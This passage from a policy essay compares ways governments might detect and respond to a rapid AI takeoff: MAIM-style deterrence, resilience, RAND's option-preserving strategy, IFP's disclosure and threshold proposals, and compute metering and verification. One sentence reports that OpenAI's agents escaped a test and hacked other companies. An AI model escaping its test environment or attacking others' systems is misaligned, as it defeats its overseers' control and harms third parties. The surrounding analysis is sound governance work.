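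Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continued its own research, improved its intelligence gathering and prepared its society for AI-driven harm. These preparations would include much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice in running essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority.

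If a takeoff is fast, part of that argument fails. In the growth model's central case, progress goes from double to ten times its earlier pace in 7.6 months, which would not feel gradual to a government. Another part probably holds, because new drugs and weapons would still need testing and factories, which could take years. Hacking is the main exception because a new ability needs no factory, so defences against it would have to come first.

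RAND researchers went further in September 2026 with a strategy called Freedom of Action, which would keep several options open until the United States knows more about how AI is developing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises seven strategies that the proposal considers. The United States could pursue dominance by leading and suppressing others, develop AI jointly with a group that includes China, or focus on preparedness through voluntary commitments and phased releases. It could also seek a verified worldwide moratorium. A harsher option than MAIM would be to halt its own most advanced work and use force, if necessary, to stop foreign programmes. It could instead accelerate and rely on markets to produce safety as a by-product. If all else failed, it could build remote, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survived.

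Each strategy depends on an assumption that nobody knows to be true. A moratorium works only if countries can restrain themselves, dominance only if one country can gain a decisive lead, and force only if AI programmes can be suppressed. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late would close off options. He recommends that the United States instead fund what several strategies require, including AI safety research, tools for tracking foreign developers' progress and compute, technology to verify agreements, national security agencies that can use AI well, and emergency plans.

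This reduces the need for warning but does not remove it. A government still has to decide when to stop waiting and choose a strategy, and a takeoff lasting a few months would force it to choose on weak evidence. In exercises Predd and colleagues ran, players who had a clear intelligence report still disagreed about how much time they had. Clark objects that American policy already amounts mostly to acceleration, so many of the options RAND wants to preserve would require a great deal of new spending.

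Resilience helps least against a rival that gains a lasting lead. Suppose two countries follow the growth model's central case, but one starts six months later and copies nothing from the other. When the second country starts, the first has software about 2.6 times as good. By the time the first reaches ten times today's pace of progress, its software is about 39 times as good as its rival's, because far more progress now happens in six months. Hardening data centres and defending the power grid would not close that gap.

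Better software may not bring lasting power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from gains that reinforce themselves, and leaves open which kind AGI would bring. The leader might reinvest its profits in chips and research faster than others could catch up, but followers might also copy its models, as Chinese developers already do through distillation. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that AI competition involves more than one contest, so a competitive strategy should include resilience. That is plausible if leads are temporary, but resilience is worth much less if the leader keeps accelerating.

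Nuclear weapons would still give a country important protection. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed country. A disarming first strike or a missile defence would have to work perfectly without a realistic test, and the nuclear-armed country could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon concludes that a leader in AI could coerce the United States or China only to a limited extent. If that is right, missing a foreign takeoff would be less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and the case for risking war to prevent one is weaker. Countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed. Fearon also expects AGI to put biological and chemical weapons within reach of more individuals, and a nuclear arsenal does not protect against attacks with those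 weapons.

### Disclosure and limits prepared in advance

Governments have far more power over domestic companies than over foreign ones, so they can get much better information about domestic AI projects without spying. IFP wants developers to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. Besides the metrics that METR and others have studied, it lists how often people review each kind of task, how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI systems compared with those designed by people, and how quickly a company makes discoveries.

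IFP would not legally require companies to publish these figures, however. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, serious incidents, whistleblower protection and the written principles that models should follow. It hopes pressure from employees and industry bodies will get companies to disclose the rest. That seems optimistic, because the company whose research is accelerating fastest has the most to lose by saying so first. The two reporting bills before Congress would close some of the gap. Existing laws in California and New York did not require OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies.

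IFP considers the commercial and security risks of disclosure manageable. It argues that leading developers in both countries probably already know the general science, and that companies could withhold specific breakthroughs. Confidential reports to the government would carry less risk than publication, but outsiders could not check the government's conclusions.

Outside auditors could test whether a company's figures were accurate. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a capable group can do this with enough access, but that it takes time. Only about three 11-week audits would fit into the 7.6 months between a doubled and a tenfold pace, even if they ran back to back. Auditors who stayed at the company and received new data every week would be faster. The six companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 will improve warning only if they show the auditors internal models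 and research records as well as written safety policies.

Even with better information, governments still have to decide how to respond, and IFP proposes that they decide in advance. Employees of AI companies had asked for the ability to "pace" automated research, a vague term that IFP turns into a conditional plan. Officials and companies would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to encourage it to move researchers and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes models safer and society more resilient.

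CAISI would write the guidelines with advice from developers, chip companies and evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would cover what human oversight automated research needs, what share of resources should go to safety, and how a company can stay commercially healthy while it shifts staff and chips. IFP does not think current automation justifies triggering such a plan, or that anyone should commit to following it exactly. It expects most of the benefit to come from working through the choices beforehand. AI progress could still become much faster than it is today, though not so fast that a jump like Mythos would happen every day.

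A threshold of this kind removes the need to prove that a takeoff has begun, which is one of the hardest parts of warning. It only requires showing that a company has passed a figure that everyone agreed on earlier. A government could, for example, set the threshold at the point where AI systems complete half of a company's research with only high-level supervision. A company would normally reach that point before full automation, and its own records would show that it had.

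Choosing a threshold would still be difficult, and there may be little time to do it. Anthropic's share was 26% in August 2026. It passed 50% around October if it followed an S-shaped curve, or will reach 50% in January 2027 if it has risen steadily. A 50% threshold might therefore be out of date before officials had finished writing the guidelines. A company near the threshold could also relabel some of its work as closely supervised.

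False alarms would do less damage here than with sabotage. A company that moved chips from research to customers would still earn money from them, and it could move them back. The main drawback is losing ground to competitors. A developer six months ahead of its foreign rivals would lose up to half its lead if it stopped its most advanced research for three months. IFP accepts that near-term policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and that disadvantage makes limits at home hard for one country to sustain alone. The limits would also do nothing directly about a takeoff in China.

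### Monitoring in place of spying

Governments could agree to extend such limits abroad if each could check that the other was complying. Under one possible design, developers would declare their large data centres, attach meters that recorded how much the chips were working and how much power they used, and keep tamper-proof records of each job. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and examine the seals, and would rerun some jobs at random to check whether the records were accurate.

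Spies have to find what a rival is trying to hide, but under an agreement the rival has to account for its own chips. Missing information would also be stronger evidence. In the earlier example of a developer that stopped publishing, silence raised a 3% estimate of the probability of a takeoff to only about 6%, because developers often go quiet for ordinary reasons. If an agreement made gaps in meter readings rare in ordinary periods, so that they occurred in only 1% of those periods but in 60% of takeoffs, a gap would raise the same estimate to 65%. An agency could also show the readings to allies and the public without exposing an informant.

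Random checks can catch forbidden research without covering every job. If a developer devoted 1% of its jobs to such research, inspectors who checked 300 jobs at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden job, however many jobs the site ran. At 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000. This assumes that they can recognise forbidden work. A meter may not distinguish research agents from customers' agents, so inspectors might have to examine what the agents were doing.

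Governments are least likely to grant that kind of access. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look alike and mix throughout the economy, so inspectors would need to examine them very closely to catch a violation, but doing so could reveal algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because bomb programmes use specialised facilities that are separate from most of the economy.

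Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, through separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts, stay in profitable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. The proposal would not detect a software takeoff, since automated AI research is not a weapon and runs on commercial chips. But governments could adapt the idea by requiring developers to keep their research chips separate from those that serve customers. Inspectors could then limit the amount of research compute without reading the research. They would need to check the customer chips only to make sure they were not used for other work.

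The technology to verify an agreement between rivals is not ready. Researchers have shown that a probe on a single chip can distinguish training from inference, but a treaty would need equipment that worked across whole data centres and withstood tampering by a state. IFP proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to build prototypes, with hardware for testing them and prizes for good designs. The consortium would also coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre, and two government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would fund further work. These are steps toward a first working system, so reliable checks across two countries are probably years away. IFP points out that limits at home may need no new technology, because a government can prosecute a company that lies to it. IFP also wants Washington to use its existing AI talks with Beijing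 to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification.

Even excellent monitoring equipment would cover only the sites a country had declared. A hidden cluster, perhaps running a stolen model, would send no readings. About a million advanced chips may stay untraced worldwide, which could fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each. Agencies would still need satellites, informants and intercepts to look for undeclared sites. An agreement would make that search easier, because analysts could set aside the declared buildings and any unexplained large data centre would itself be a violation.

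### When a clearer view provokes an attack

All these proposals for disclosure and monitoring depend on the assumption that governments behave better when they know more. The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends that assumption in the 2025 collection. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do and assume the worst. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks fast, visible progress would be safer because rivals could update their expectations along the way.

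Under Kreps's proposal, governments and competing companies would need to see only test results, the size of training runs and similar signals. Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret. The argument depends on full AGI being 15 to 30 years away, and on shared AI simulations eventually helping leaders understand each other. A takeoff in the next few years would leave no time to build those simulations.

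Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Better intelligence would not remove that motive, because it would confirm the fear if the rival really was close.

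Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the technology itself. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they expected a decisive loss. They might instead be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the results and apply them better. In that case, if they saw clearly that the Americans were ahead, they would spy more but not attack. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to oversell what its AI could do militarily. That advice is hard to follow when companies attract investors by making such claims.

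The earlier examples of alarms and attacks show why both sides of this argument can be right. Suppose the chance of a takeoff is 3% each month, and a warning system catches 80% of takeoffs but raises false alarms in 10% of quiet months. An alarm then raises the probability of a takeoff to only 20%, so a government that requires a 67% probability before attacking never attacks. If disclosure cuts the rate of false alarms to 1%, an alarm raises the probability to 71%, and the government attacks. Over 1,000 months, it would attack about 34 times, and about ten of those attacks would be mistakes.

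A more fearful government, with a threshold of 7%, would attack after every alarm under either system. Better information would cut its attacks from 121 to 34, and its mistaken attacks from 97 to ten. Better information therefore restrains leaders who would act on a faint suspicion, but it can also give cautious leaders the confidence to strike. The numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the important possibility that a country might decide not to start a takeoff if it knows its rivals can see one.

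Transparency is more likely to help if governments agree on limits first, or at least at the same time. Figures that show only how far ahead a country is may frighten its rival, while evidence that the country is keeping to an agreed limit gives the rival a reason to wait. American companies have begun to publish automation metrics without any such limit, which gives Beijing a better view of the American lead but no assurance about how Washington will use it.

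Vaynman and Volpe are less worried, because they expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public and the leading countries to reach each milestone at about the same time. Breakthroughs look less likely to stay public now that Anthropic and OpenAI have models well ahead of those they sell. If public products keep falling behind internal ones, governments will have to trust companies' reports or guess how capable the internal models are.

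### Comparing the policies

Governments can combine these policies, but some of them conflict. A country that hides and hardens its data centres also makes them harder for a rival to monitor. A country that prepares to sabotage foreign projects will find it harder to convince others that its inspectors are only there to count chips. Resilience and disclosure at home are easier to combine, and a government can pursue both without Beijing's agreement.

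The table compares the policies, assuming that governments start from where they were in December 2026. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these policies on AI.

| Policy | Early detection needed | Cost of a false alarm | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage (MAIM) | Very high: the right project, at the right stage | Very high: retaliation and possibly war | Soon after an attack, if it succeeds |
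| Resilience (AGI Rideout) | Low: warning mainly helps set priorities | Low: money and some efficiency | Months for urgent repairs, years for the rest |
| Keeping options open (Freedom of Action) | Moderate: leaders must know when to commit | Low until they commit | Years to build, then as fast as the chosen strategy |
| Reporting and audits at home | None to begin | Low: staff time and some risk to secrets | Months once companies or Congress agree |
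| Limits with thresholds set in advance | Moderate, but mostly from a government's own companies | Moderate: lost research time and a smaller lead | Weeks, if the plans are ready |
| Verified agreement | Low at declared sites, high for hidden ones | Moderate: a dispute, or the end of the agreement | Probably years |
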